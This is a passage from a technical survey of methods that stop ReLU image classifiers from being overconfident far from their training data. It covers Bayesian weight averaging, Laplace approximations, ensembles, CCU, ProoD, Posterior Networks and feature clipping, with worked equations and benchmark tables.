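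Training on outlier images helps a great deal on the CIFAR datasets, and AOE lost only about 0.3 points of classification accuracy. Some of the gain on the near groups may come from using Tiny ImageNet photographs as outliers, because the near groups contain other classes from the same collection. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure improved on ordinary confidence by 8 points for the near group but by less than 4 for the far group.

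The order reverses for the far group on ImageNet-200, a selection of 200 ImageNet classes. There, the plain energy score, without outlier training, beat all six outlier-based methods that Wan and colleagues tested. The best of the six, which puts outliers in a separate class, reached 89.8%.

Training on outliers can also harm the classifier's main task. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* compared two CIFAR-10 classifiers, one trained with outlier exposure on the same Tiny ImageNet photographs. Exposure improved detection on most datasets of new classes, though not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers. But it lowered classification accuracy by more than 10% on images of the known classes whose appearance had changed. A network that has learned to be unsure about strange-looking images may also become unsure about strange-looking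 examples of classes it knows, such as trucks.

Suitable outliers are not always available, either. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of detecting faults in industrial machines from their sound. Engineers can record plenty of audio from working machines, but faults are infrequent, so varied recordings of them are much harder to obtain.

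## The case for averaging over network weights

Training on noise or outlier images still produces a single setting of the weights, which fixes the slope of every logit along every distant ray. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, consider reliance on one setting the primary cause of the overconfidence. Many other settings would fit the training data about as well but give different predictions for distant inputs. Averaging these predictions should lower the confidence far from the data and keep it high nearby, where the predictions are similar. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) also attributes overconfidence partly to using a single weight vector.

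### A distribution over weights

Bayesian methods start with a prior, a distribution over weights that describes which are plausible before training. They multiply the prior by the probability that the network assigns to the training labels, then rescale the product to get the posterior. Weight decay corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred on zero, so ordinary training with weight decay searches for the posterior's peak and ignores the rest of the distribution.

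The full posterior of a deep network is too complicated to compute. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, with covariance

Σ = (H + I/τ²)⁻¹

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, I is the identity matrix and τ² is the variance of the prior. Suppose τ² = 1. A direction in which the loss has curvature 99 gets a variance of 0.01, because the data pin it down. A direction that doesn't affect the loss keeps the prior's variance of 1.

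This calculation works on a trained network without retraining. The last-layer version takes even less computation because it treats only the last layer's weights as uncertain. Kristiadi and colleagues classified the CIFAR-10 test images with it in 1.7 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for the ordinary network and 151 seconds for a version that covers all layers.

The method still requires a choice of τ². A larger value lowers confidence everywhere, including on familiar images. Kristiadi and colleagues chose the value that best combined accurate, confident predictions on validation images with uncertain predictions on uniform noise. Their method therefore also uses noise as tuning data, but only to set this one parameter.

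### Confidence along a ray

With two classes, only the difference f = f1 − f2 matters, and the probability of class 1 is σ(f), where σ now stands for the logistic function 1 / (1 + exp(−f)). A Gaussian over the last layer's weights makes f Gaussian too, with some mean m and variance v. For a Gaussian over all the weights, this holds approximately. The average of σ(f) has no exact formula, but a standard approximation is

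averaged probability of class 1 ≈ σ(m / √(1 + πv/8))

The mean m is the output of the trained network. Dividing it by a positive number doesn't change its sign, so the predicted class stays the same and only the confidence drops.

Let h be the output of the last hidden layer, and μ the mean of the weights that turn h into f. If the last layer has no offsets, m = ⟨μ, h⟩ and v = hᵀΣh. Far out on a typical ray, h grows in proportion to α, so m grows linearly and v quadratically. The square root of v then grows linearly, like m, so the ratio settles at a constant.

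For example, if m = 2α and v = α², the ratio tends to 2/√(π/8), about 3.19, and the confidence tends to about 96%. The table also includes a variance that grows cubically, which the next subsection explains.

| Scale α | One weight setting | Variance α² | Variance α³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 84% | 84% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 96% | 73% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 96% | 58% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 96% | 51% |

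Far from the data, almost every weight setting gives one of the two classes a probability near 1, so the averaged confidence is the share of settings that favour class 1. For a Gaussian whose mean is twice its standard deviation, that share is 97.7%, slightly above the approximation's 96%.

The confidence still rises, from 84% towards its limit of 96%. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that in networks without offsets, the confidence eventually approaches its limit from below. A detector can therefore flag distant inputs only if the limit is lower than the confidence on familiar inputs. If the variance were 100α² instead of α², the limit would be 58%, which is low enough to be useful.

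Their bound for the last-layer version is

limiting confidence ≤ σ(|μ| / √(π λ_min/8))

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, the least variance that the Gaussian has in any direction. It follows because m is at most |μ||h| and v is at least λ_min|h|², so |h| cancels. With |μ| = 2 and λ_min = 1, the bound is 96%. With λ_min = 0.01, it differs from 100% by about 10⁻¹⁴, so the guarantee is worthless in practice. The bound for all layers replaces |μ| with |u|/s_min(J). Here u is the gradient of f with respect to the input in the last linear region, J contains the derivatives of u with respect to the weights, and s_min(J) is its smallest singular value.

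### Infinitely many ReLU features

*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), by the same three researchers, makes the variance grow faster than quadratically. Take a single input number x and ReLU features max(0, x − c), each with an independent random weight of mean zero. A feature that switches on at c contributes (x − c)² to the variance, up to a constant. With ten features, at c = 0, 1, ..., 9, all of them are on beyond x = 9, and moving from x = 100 to x = 1,000 multiplies the variance by about 100. If features continue to switch on at every whole number, the same move multiplies it by nearly 1,000. In the limit of infinitely many, closely spaced features, the variance is proportional to

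∫₀ˣ (x − c)² dc = x³/3

Kristiadi and colleagues place such features in both directions along every input dimension and add the resulting random function to each logit. They assume that, after centring and scaling, the data lie near the origin, where the extra variance is negligible. Far from the origin, the extra variance dominates, and the ratio m/√(1 + πv/8) shrinks like 1/√α. Under the same kind of approximation, they prove that the confidence tends to 1/K for any number of classes K, whereas their earlier theorems cover only two classes.

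The number of features must be infinite because Hein and colleagues' proof of overconfidence relies on a ray crossing only finitely many linear regions. The added functions keep bending however far the ray extends, so the proof does not apply.

### Measurements on distant noise

The first paper tested the Laplace approximations on uniform noise images multiplied by 2,000. The table gives the average confidence on this noise, followed by the AUROC for distinguishing it from familiar images. The all-layer version in the last column simplifies the covariance to save memory.

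| Training data | Ordinary network | Last-layer Laplace | All-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0%, 0.1% | 99.9%, 9.6% | 55.6%, 97.3% |
| SVHN | 98.7%, 11.9% | 27.5%, 99.6% | 62.4%, 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7%, 10.9% | 17.4%, 100.0% | 61.8%, 87.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.5%, 2.8% | 5.9%, 99.9% | 37.1%, 84.2% |

The ordinary networks ranked nearly all the noise as more familiar than real images. The last-layer version corrected this on three datasets but failed on MNIST. Kristiadi and colleagues suspect that the variances were too small there, which the bound allows. The gains were much smaller on ordinary unfamiliar images. For CIFAR-10 against house numbers, the AUROC rose from 95.8% to 96.4%.

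The second paper added the infinite features to several Bayesian networks and again multiplied noise by 2,000. For the all-layer version, confidence fell from 64.5% to 29.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 63.4% to 27.5% on SVHN. The ideal is 10%, but the researchers averaged only ten sampled predictions. If ten networks each choose one of ten classes at random with full certainty, the most popular class gets 27.5% of the votes on average, so the SVHN result is as good as ten samples allow.

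On MNIST, even noise within the normal pixel range led to overconfidence. The ordinary network's average confidence on this noise was 100.0%, compared with 99.9% for an ensemble of separately trained networks and 95.7% for the last-layer version. Adding the infinite features to the last-layer version lowered its average confidence to 15.1%.

Better detection of unfamiliar inputs can make confidence less accurate on familiar images. When Kristiadi and colleagues used noise to tune the infinite features for CIFAR-10, average confidence on the test images fell from 93.4% to 85.9%, while accuracy stayed at 94.3%. Tuning on familiar images alone avoided most of this drop.

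### Why ensembles and dropout settle at fixed values

Ulmer and Cinà proved that averaging over any finite number of ReLU networks leaves the uncertainty constant far from the data. Their theorem covers ensembles and dropout, where each random choice of switched-off units gives a different network. As in their single-network result, only one feature grows, but now every network's V must have no zero entries. Each network's class probabilities then converge, and so does anything computed from them.

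Suppose nine of ten networks become certain of class 1 and the tenth becomes certain of class 2. Four common measures then have these limits:

| Measure | Limit in this example |
|---|---|
| Averaged softmax confidence | 90% |
| Class variance (variance of each class's probability across networks, averaged over classes) | 0.09 |
| Predictive entropy (entropy of the averaged probabilities) | 0.33 |
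| Mutual information (predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the single networks) | 0.33 |

If all ten networks chose class 1, the confidence would be 100% and the other measures would be zero, the same as for the most familiar input.

Ulmer and Cinà plotted these measures for classifiers trained on two crescent-shaped clusters. A single network, a dropout network and an ordinary ensemble all had open-ended regions of constant uncertainty that stretched far beyond the data. The effect was weaker in an anchored ensemble, whose training encourages its members to differ. This suggests that how much the members disagree matters more than the averaging itself.

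Kristiadi and colleagues agree in their first paper that the averaged confidence settles at a constant, but they count a limit below 100% as an improvement. Ulmer and Cinà object that a detector can't reliably recognise unfamiliar inputs if the network is as certain beyond the data as it is within it.

The assumptions also differ. Kristiadi and colleagues scale the whole input and consider two classes. Their Gaussian has some variance in every direction, so at least a few weight settings must predict the other class. Ulmer and Cinà allow any number of classes and don't require the networks' predictions to differ, so their theorem permits the worst case, in which every network predicts the same class with full confidence. The MNIST ensemble came close to this worst case on noise.

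A model can converge to a fixed value without being overconfident. The infinite-feature model also converges, but to 1/K, the most uncertain value possible. A finite ensemble can do well too if its members disagree enough. In Elflein's test, the variance across five classifiers almost perfectly separated images multiplied by 255 from familiar images.

### What averaging does to the energy

These results all concern averaged class probabilities, but the energy score uses logits. The obvious way to combine weight averaging with the energy score is to average the logits over the weight settings and compute the energy from those averages.

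Under the last-layer Laplace approximation, averaging the logits over the weights gives exactly the logits of the ordinary network, because the Gaussian is centred on the trained weights and the logits are linear in the last layer's weights. The infinite features have mean zero, so they don't change the average logits either.

Suppose each output weight of the small network from the earlier sections varies around its current value with a standard deviation of 2. At (α, 0), the difference between the logits then has mean 3α and variance 8α². The averaged confidence is 81% at (1, 0) and 84% at (10, 0), and it never exceeds 84.5% along this ray. But the average logits at (10, 0) are still 20 and −10, so the energy is still −20.

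Ensembles can do slightly better, because their members have different slopes. The average of several ReLU networks is also a piecewise affine function with finitely many pieces, and its slopes are the averages of the members' slopes. Suppose two networks have the logits (α, −α) and a third has (−α, α). As α grows, the averaged confidence tends to 67%, which reflects the disagreement. The averaged logits are α/3 and −α/3, so the energy still falls without limit, at a third of the original rate. It stops falling only if the positive slopes cancel completely.

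Averaging the energies instead of the logits is no better. In the same example, each network's energy is close to −α, so their average is too.

Averaging the unnormalised density, exp(−E(x)), is worse. If a logit is Gaussian with mean m and variance v, the average of its exponential is exp(m + v/2), so uncertainty raises the average and makes an input look more familiar. With m = 2α and v = α², the exponent at α = 10 is 70, compared with 20 if the variance were zero. With the cubic variance that fixes the confidence, v = α³, the exponent is 520.

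Shrinking the logits according to their variance does stop the energy from falling. For several classes, the approximation used in the second paper divides each average logit m_k by √(1 + πv_k/8) before the softmax. When the variance v_k grows quadratically, the energy of these shrunken logits levels off, though possibly at a value in the familiar range. When the variance grows cubically, the energy tends to −log K. For ten classes that is −2.3, well above the −9 or lower that is typical of familiar CIFAR-10 images in the measurements above. Kristiadi and colleagues used the shrunken logits only to compute class probabilities, but the same correction could in principle fix an energy score.

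Averaged logits can still help with ordinary images. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, averaged the logits of 500 sampled networks and used the largest average as the score, which behaves much like the energy score. With 5,000 training images from CIFAR-10, this score had an AUROC of 93.0% on house numbers and 97.6% on textures, compared with 91.4% and 95.3% for the largest logit of an ordinary network. Mutual information, which measures disagreement directly, reached only 56.4% on textures. Disagreement among the sampled networks probably makes their logits partly cancel on unfamiliar images. These tests used images with ordinary pixel values, so they don't contradict the calculation for distant images.

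### Does the uncertainty follow the data?

Unlike the four measures computed after the softmax, the variance of the logits keeps growing with distance from the training data, so it could serve as a warning on its own. The signal can be very strong in regression networks, which have no softmax. In one of Kristiadi and colleagues' tests, on housing data, the last-layer version's error bar averaged 0.4 near the training data and 823 on noise multiplied by 2,000.

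Miani (2026), in *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, compares variance from uncertain weights with variance that the network predicts as an extra output. Both models turned points in a plane into images of handwritten digits. The network that predicted its own variance predicted the lowest variance in a region far from the training points, because it had to extrapolate the variance like any other output. The variance from uncertain weights was reasonable there.

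However, an input can be far from the training data and still be close to the origin. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, studied infinitely wide networks, where Bayesian inference for regression can be exact. They found that with common architectures, the uncertainty did not reflect where the training data lay, and networks of ordinary width gave consistent results. One possible reason is that in ReLU networks, the variance at x before training depends only on the length of x, and observing data can only reduce it. An unfamiliar input near the origin can therefore never get much uncertainty, even if all the training data lie elsewhere. The variance before training is also quadratic in the length of x, so infinite width alone doesn't produce cubic growth.

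D'Angelo and Henning also give a simpler argument against relying on Bayesian inference alone. If only two functions are possible and they differ everywhere, enough data from any one region will identify the right one, leaving no uncertainty about the function even where there is no data. A Bayesian network's uncertainty far from the training data therefore depends on which functions its prior allows, and they argue that priors which help a network generalise can make it less uncertain on unfamiliar inputs.

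*Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) treats some of that lost uncertainty as an advantage. Its approximation follows the curved valleys of weight space along which predictions barely change. On the two-crescent data, it concentrated uncertainty along the class boundary and far from the data. But it is also meant to stay confident away from the data wherever a pattern the network has learned still holds.

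Miani points out that storing more than a few copies of a model with billions of weights is unrealistic, which rules out large ensembles, and describes restricting uncertainty to the last layer as a heuristic. Miani's alternative assigns a variance of one to directions in weight space that, to first order, don't change the predictions on the training data, and a variance of zero to all other directions. The smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix is therefore zero, which raises Kristiadi and colleagues' bound on the confidence to 100%. Their theorem then no longer guarantees that the method is uncertain far from the training data, although it may still be uncertain about many distant inputs.

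## The case for building low confidence into the classifier

Averaging over weights lowers confidence far from the training data only if different weight settings disagree there. Another group of methods changes the classifier's formula so that confidence is low far from the data whatever the network learns. Hein and colleagues had called for this kind of change to the architecture.

Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020) argue in *Posterior Network* that it is "hopeless" to try to represent everything outside the training distribution with an explicit set of examples. This is a general reason to constrain the model's form instead of relying on outlier examples, since a constraint also covers kinds of input that nobody thought to collect.

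### Logits made of bumps

The simplest classifier with this property is a radial basis function network. It builds its logits from bumps centred on the training inputs x_l:

f_k(x) = Σ_l w_kl exp(−γ|x − x_l|²)

Each bump has height 1 at its centre and fades to zero with distance, faster for larger γ. Training sets the weights w_kl.

Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training input, and let A be the largest value of Σ_l |w_jl − w_kl| for any two classes j and k. Hein and colleagues prove that every class probability lies within ε of 1/K whenever

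r² ≥ (1/γ) log(A / log(1 + Kε))

The result holds because, at distance r, no bump is higher than exp(−γr²), so two logits differ by at most A exp(−γr²). The condition keeps this difference below log(1 + Kε), so the largest probability is at most (1 + Kε)/K, or 1/K + ε.

With ten classes, γ = 1 and A = 100, every class gets a probability between 9% and 11% beyond a distance of 2.64 from the training data. Weights a hundred times larger would increase this distance only to 3.40, because the distance depends on A only through a logarithm.

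Far from the training data, all the logits tend to zero, so the energy levels off at −log K, which is about −2.3 for ten classes. Any threshold below that value flags every sufficiently distant input. The normaliser is still infinite, but detection depends only on how the energy ranks inputs.

Comparing raw inputs is a weakness of these networks because the distance between two photographs' pixel values is a poor guide to whether they show the same kind of thing. Hein and colleagues called a similar theorem for neural networks a very important open problem.

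### Mixing in a uniform prediction

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, kept the ReLU classifier and mixed its prediction with a uniform one:

p(y | x) = q(x) · softmax_y(x) + (1 − q(x)) / K

The weight q(x) is the estimated probability that x is familiar,

q(x) = p_in(x) / (p_in(x) + λ p_out(x))

where p_in and p_out are estimated densities of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The constant λ is the assumed ratio of unfamiliar to familiar inputs, which they set to 1. Mixing lowers the confidence but keeps the classes in the same order, so the predicted class doesn't change. They call the method certified certain uncertainty, or CCU.

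Each density is a mixture of 100 Gaussians, trained jointly with the classifier. The unfamiliar examples come from 80 Million Tiny Images, which Hendrycks and colleagues used for outlier exposure. Gaussians can be controlled far from the data through their widths alone, whereas Meinke and Hein saw no direct way to control more powerful density models there. At every training step, they force each Gaussian in p_out to be at least twice as wide as the widest one in p_in.

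The wider Gaussian always wins in the end. With a single input number and one Gaussian per density, both centred on zero and with standard deviations of 1 and 2,

p_in(x) / p_out(x) = 2 exp(−3x²/8)

At x = 0 the ratio is 2 and q is 67%. At x = 4 the ratio is 0.005, so even if the softmax assigns probability 1 to one of ten classes, the final confidence is only 10.4%. More generally, Meinke and Hein prove that for any ε, there is an explicit distance from the training data beyond which no class gets more than (1 + ε)/K.

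That distance can be large when the input has many numbers. With 3,072 of them, the factor 2 in the example becomes 2^3072, and the two densities are equal at a distance of about 75 from the centre. A typical draw from the narrower Gaussian lies at about 55. The model leaves the classifier's confidence nearly unchanged up to almost 75, and switches to the uniform prediction just beyond it. Real mixtures have many centres and fitted widths, but the example shows why such a model may do little to lower confidence on unfamiliar photographs.

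CCU also limits the confidence over a whole volume of inputs. Take a ball of radius R around a point. By the triangle inequality, no input in the ball can be more than R closer to a Gaussian's centre than the point itself, or more than R farther away. This gives a highest possible p_in and a lowest possible p_out for the whole ball. If b is their ratio,

confidence ≤ (1/K) · (1 + Kb/λ) / (1 + b/λ)

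With ten classes and λ = 1, the confidence stays below 11% throughout the ball if b is at most about 0.011.

Meinke and Hein computed the largest such ball around each of 200 noise images and searched it for inputs on which the classifier was highly confident. They counted a search as successful if it found an input on which the classifier was more confident than on the median familiar image. On all five training datasets, every search succeeded against an ordinary classifier, an ensemble of five and a network trained with outlier exposure. Searches succeeded at most 3.5% of the time against ACET, which trains against this kind of search, and never against CCU. The test favours CCU, since CCU's guarantee determined where to search. It still exposes a fault in the other methods, because these balls contained no training or test images.

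CCU did about as well as outlier exposure on ordinary unfamiliar images. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, it raised the AUROC on CIFAR-100 images from 87.3% to 94.2%, while outlier exposure reached 95.3%. On uniform noise, CCU reached 100.0% and outlier exposure 98.8%. Meinke and colleagues later left CCU out of their comparisons because, they said, it offers no benefit over outlier exposure unless the unfamiliar inputs are very far from the data.

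### A detector with negative weights

Meinke and colleagues kept the mixture but replaced the two densities with a small second network, g. They call the combination ProoD, and its weight is

q(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g(x)))

The last layer of g has only negative weights. To enforce this, they write each weight as −exp(v) and train v instead.

Far out along a ray, each feature in the last hidden layer of g either stays constant or grows, because a ReLU output can't keep falling without dropping below zero. Since the weights on these features are negative, any growth lowers g. So q tends to 0, and every class probability tends to 1/K, whatever the main classifier does. This is why ProoD avoided overconfidence in the earlier test with growing noise. Unlike CCU's theorem, ProoD's theorem doesn't give a distance at which the confidence must be low.

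The exceptions are directions in which every feature stays constant, so g stays constant too, possibly at a high value. Meinke and colleagues looked for such directions by gradient ascent on g, first at a distance of 100 from the origin and then at 1,000. In all 100 directions they found, q fell to zero farther out. Exceptions are therefore unlikely in practice, but a search of this size can't rule them out.

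ProoD also guarantees a limit on confidence near each unfamiliar image. The confidence is at most 1/K + (1 − 1/K)q(x), so an upper bound on q over a neighbourhood limits the confidence there. Meinke and colleagues compute the bound on q with interval bound propagation, as in GOOD. They need to apply this method only to g, so the classifier itself can have any architecture.

Meinke and colleagues first train the detector on familiar images and on the worst case within 0.01 per pixel of each outlier. They then freeze it and train the classifier with outlier exposure on the combined prediction. Because the first stage treats familiar and unfamiliar inputs as equally common, q tends to be too low, and they correct this by adding a constant to g. For CIFAR-10 they chose 3, which multiplies the odds of familiarity by about 20. They don't fit the constant during training, because it would keep growing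 until the guarantee near the outliers was worthless.

### The same constraint on the energy

CCU and ProoD correct the class probabilities but leave the classifier's logits unchanged. An energy score computed from those logits can still fall without limit, so a detector would have to use q or the corrected confidence instead. Elflein applied the negative weights to the classifier itself, which corrects the energy directly.

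Let h(x) be the output of the last hidden layer after its ReLU, and let every entry of the output weights w_k be negative. Then E(αx) provably tends to infinity as α grows, unless h stays constant far out along the ray αx.

Beyond some α, the ray stays in one linear region, where h(αx) = αu + d for fixed vectors u and d. No entry of u can be negative, because the matching feature would eventually fall below zero. If u is not zero, ⟨w_k, u⟩ is negative for every class k. Each logit

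f_k(αx) = α⟨w_k, u⟩ + ⟨w_k, d⟩ + b_k

then tends to minus infinity. The sum of the exponentials tends to zero, and the energy tends to infinity.

The last activation must be an ordinary ReLU. Leaky ReLU allows negative features, and a negative feature times a negative weight raises the logit.

The constraint also bounds the energy from below. With non-negative features and negative weights, no logit can exceed its offset b_k, so the energy is at least −log Σ_k exp b_k, even in the exceptional directions. Elflein adds that the density tends to zero far from the data, but this also requires a finite normaliser, which exists only if no direction is exceptional.

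Negative weights do not restrict what the classifier can predict. Subtracting the same number from a feature's weight for every class lowers all the logits equally, so the softmax stays the same. In the small network from the earlier sections, subtracting 3 from the weights of h1 and h2 gives

f1 = −h1 − 4h2 − 3h3

f2 = −4h1 − h2 − h3

| Input (x1, x2) | Softmax confidence, both versions | Original energy | Energy with negative weights |
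|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 95.3% | −2.05 | 0.95 |
| (10, 0) | almost 100% | −20.0 | 10.0 |
| (0, −10) | 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The energy now rises from (1, 0) to (10, 0), as it should, but softmax confidence still tends to 100%. Elflein's Energy-Prior Network avoids this overconfidence if its energy rises far from the data. That rise was a necessary assumption in the earlier proof, but negative weights can guarantee it in all but the exceptional directions.

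The last row of the table shows a remaining problem. At (0, −10) and every point below it, all the features are off and the energy is at its minimum. If the training data lie near (1, 0), a detector that accepts them must also accept all of these points. With negative weights, inputs that activate no features look the most familiar, which is the reverse of what the familiarity hypothesis says about ordinary networks. Changing the weights of a finished classifier in this way could therefore spoil its ranking of photographs. The constraint makes more sense during training, if training also teaches the features to respond to unfamiliar inputs.

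Elflein tested it on models that learned labels and density together, using sliced score matching for the density. In earlier results, adding labels to sliced score matching hurt detection of noise and other non-natural inputs. The table gives AUC-PR with familiar images as the positive class, and a score near 31% again means total failure.

| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Without the constraint | With negative weights |
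|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers, pixel values 0 to 255 | 30.7% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 64.2% | 84.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 46.5% | 71.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 66.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Noise | 33.7% | 99.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST digits | 99.2% | 89.1% |

The theorem predicts the result in the first row, but not the large gain on ordinary house numbers, since those images lie within the normal pixel range. Elflein suggests that the constraint may also regularise training. Results on the digits got worse. None of these results show how the constraint would affect a classifier trained on labels alone.

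### Densities over learned features

Another option is to let a network extract features and to measure familiarity by a density over them. The Posterior Network of Charpentier and colleagues first compresses an input x into a short feature vector z. For each class c, it then computes a pseudo-count, an estimate of how many training examples of that class support the prediction:

β_c = N_c · p(z | c)

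The pseudo-count for class c is β_c = N_c p(z | c), where N_c is the number of training examples of class c and p(z | c) is the density of that class's feature vectors at z. The classifier gives class c a probability proportional to 1 + β_c. Suppose there are ten classes with 5,000 examples each, and only one class has any density at z. If that density is 0.1, the pseudo-count is 500 and the class gets a probability of 98.2%. If the density is 0.000001, the pseudo-count is 0.005 and the class gets 10.0%.

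Each density comes from a normalising flow, a model built from invertible steps so that its density always integrates to 1. The pseudo-counts over the whole feature space therefore add up to the number of training examples, so high evidence in one place forces low evidence elsewhere. Dirichlet networks that compute evidence directly from logits have no such limit on the total, which is how the small network's evidence could reach 485 million.

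*Natural Posterior Network* (2021) proves a theorem about feature extractors that compute z = Vx + a in each linear region. If the rows of V are linearly independent in every region and the density has bounded derivatives, then for almost every x, the density at the features of αx tends to zero as α grows. This happens because Vx is almost never zero, so the features grow without bound, and a normalised density must tend to zero there. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), which predicts the responses of single cells, uses the same theorem to argue that its evidence vanishes far from the training set. These results agree with Elflein's earlier test, in which Posterior Networks scored perfectly on images multiplied by 255.

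The guarantee concerns features, but a network can give different inputs the same features. Elflein's Posterior Network used ten features. For CIFAR-10, these come from 3,072 pixel values, so each linear region has at least 3,062 independent directions in which the input can change without changing any of the features. An input that moves from a familiar image along one of these directions keeps its full evidence while it stays in the region, however far it moves if the region is unbounded in that direction. This is consistent with the theorem because a randomly chosen ray from the origin almost never points exactly in such a direction. If a feature is off throughout an outer region, its row of V is zero, so the rows are no longer independent and the theorem doesn't apply.

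Elflein describes two designs that try to make the features reflect distances between inputs. DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), by van Amersfoort and colleagues, uses a radial basis function network on top of learned features and penalizes gradients to keep the features smooth. Its confidence falls as the features move away from every class centre. SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process), by J. Liu and colleagues, limits how much each layer can stretch its input and ends in a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty rises with distance from the training features. A later design by van Amersfoort and colleagues approximates the Gaussian process and is nearly as accurate as ordinary classifiers.

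Limiting how much the layers can stretch distances helps to preserve distance in residual networks, where each block returns its input plus a correction. If the correction changes at most half as fast as the input, the block keeps at least half the distance between any two inputs. Ten such blocks keep at least 1/1,024 of it, which is a weak but nontrivial guarantee. The guarantee fails if any layer outputs fewer numbers than it receives, because that layer must ignore some directions within each linear region. Low confidence then holds only for inputs that are far from the training data in feature space, and an input can be far from the data in input space without being far in feature space.

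### Why not a density over the inputs?

A normalised density over the pixels themselves would avoid the problem of ignored directions, but it can still rate unfamiliar images as more familiar than the training data. Elflein trained a normalising flow on CIFAR-10 images and tested it on house numbers. The AUC-PR was 100.0% with pixel values from 0 to 255. With normal pixel values it was 31.6%, so the flow rated nearly all of those house numbers as more familiar than CIFAR-10 images. Images of a single uniform colour gave 30.9%.

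The flow had a finite normaliser and behaved correctly far from the training data, but it still failed almost completely on ordinary images. Other researchers have found that flows mostly learn local patterns that all natural images share, such as smoothness. Images of house numbers are smooth and simple, so they get a high density. Charpentier and colleagues cite such failures, along with the difficulty of estimating densities in many dimensions, as reasons for working with a few learned features. This choice reintroduces the problem of ignored directions, because changes to an image that leave those features the same don't affect the density.

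### The price of a guarantee

ProoD loses almost no accuracy. It classified 95.0% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, the same as an ordinary network, and 77.2% of CIFAR-100 images, compared with 77.4%. CCU lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 76.7% to 74.1%. Methods that train a density also often lose more accuracy than ProoD. In Elflein's tests on CIFAR-10, an ordinary classifier reached 92.3%, a Posterior Network 90.9%, and the two versions of the Energy-Prior Network 90.4% and 83.4%.

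ProoD's detector takes up 11 megabytes, less than a third of the classifier's size. Training it for CIFAR took about 16 hours on one graphics card, compared with a little over four hours for the classifier, although Meinke and colleagues say a tenth of the training would have been enough. They also trained a separate classifier for each of seven values of the constant added to g before choosing one. Charpentier and colleagues' objection still partly applies, because ProoD needs a suitable collection of outliers to perform well on photographs, even though its guarantee at great distances follows from the negative weights.

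On photographs, the gains over outlier exposure are small or absent. The table gives AUROC, and the last column shows the lowest AUROC that ProoD can fall to if an attacker changes every pixel of the unfamiliar images by up to 0.01. "Animals" contains ImageNet photographs of nine types of animal.

| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Ordinary | Outlier exposure | ProoD | ProoD, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
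| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 93.8% | 97.3% | 98.3% | 53.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 81.9% | 92.3% | 91.5% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 77.7% | 77.4% | 76.6% | 17.3% |
| Animals | Flowers | 92.3% | 96.9% | 96.9% | 57.5% |

Attacks reduced the AUROC of the ordinary networks and of outlier exposure to below 1% in all four rows, so the guarantees are progress against an adversary. Without an attack, ProoD did slightly worse than the ordinary network on CIFAR-10 images, the unfamiliar set most like its CIFAR-100 training data.

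Meinke and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 detector g without the classifier. Its AUROC was 72.6% on house numbers and 62.9% on CIFAR-100 images, while the full model reached 98.3% and 89.8%. So the part of ProoD that guarantees low confidence far from the training data detects unfamiliar photographs poorly by itself, and most of the full model's performance on them comes from training the classifier with outliers.

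## The case for correcting the energy after training

The designs in the previous section mostly require training a new model. Many people who need a detector already have a trained classifier, and some no longer have its training data. They can correct only the score and leave the classifier and its predictions unchanged. Some corrections cap the features that feed the last layer, so that the energy can't fall without limit. Others add a term that rises as the features move away from those of the training data.

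### Clipping the last features

Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, looked at the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Familiar photographs gave features of similar average size, while unfamiliar ones made a few features very large. Their method, also called ReAct, replaces each feature h_i with min(h_i, c) before the network computes its logits:

f_k(x) = Σ_i w_ki min(h_i, c) + b_k

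They set the constant c so that 90% of the feature values on familiar images fall below it.

If the features come from a ReLU, each clipped feature lies between 0 and c. A logit is then largest when every feature with a positive weight equals c and all the others are 0, so

f_k(x) ≤ U_k = c Σ_i max(w_ki, 0) + b_k

This gives the energy a lower bound, E(x) ≥ −log Σ_k exp U_k, at any distance from the training data. The bound doesn't hold if the features come from a leaky ReLU, because they can be arbitrarily negative.

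Clipping the features puts a floor under the energy, which stops it from diverging but can't make a distant input look unfamiliar. The same floor applies to familiar inputs, so any threshold that accepts them lies above it. A distant input is detected only if its energy settles above that threshold. Far along a ray, each feature either stays constant or grows until it is clipped, so the energy levels off at a value that depends on which features grow.

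In the small network from the earlier sections, suppose the familiar inputs lie near (1, 0), where the energy is −2.05, and c = 1.5, which puts the floor at −3.69. At (10, 0), clipping reduces h1 from 10 to 1.5, which gives logits of 3 and −1.5 and an energy of −3.01 instead of −20. The point (10,000, 0) gets the same energy. A detector that accepts (1, 0) still accepts both of these points and ranks them as more familiar. Lowering c to 1 would only give all three points the same energy.

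In the original tests on photographs, with ImageNet as the training data, clipping cut the share of unfamiliar images accepted from 58.4% to 31.4%. The result depended on c, which Sun and colleagues set to 1 after testing on images of Gaussian noise. The share was 44.6% with c = 2.25 and 74.6% with c = 0.5, which is worse than without clipping. Lowering c to raise the floor on the energy therefore soon removes the differences that the score relies on.

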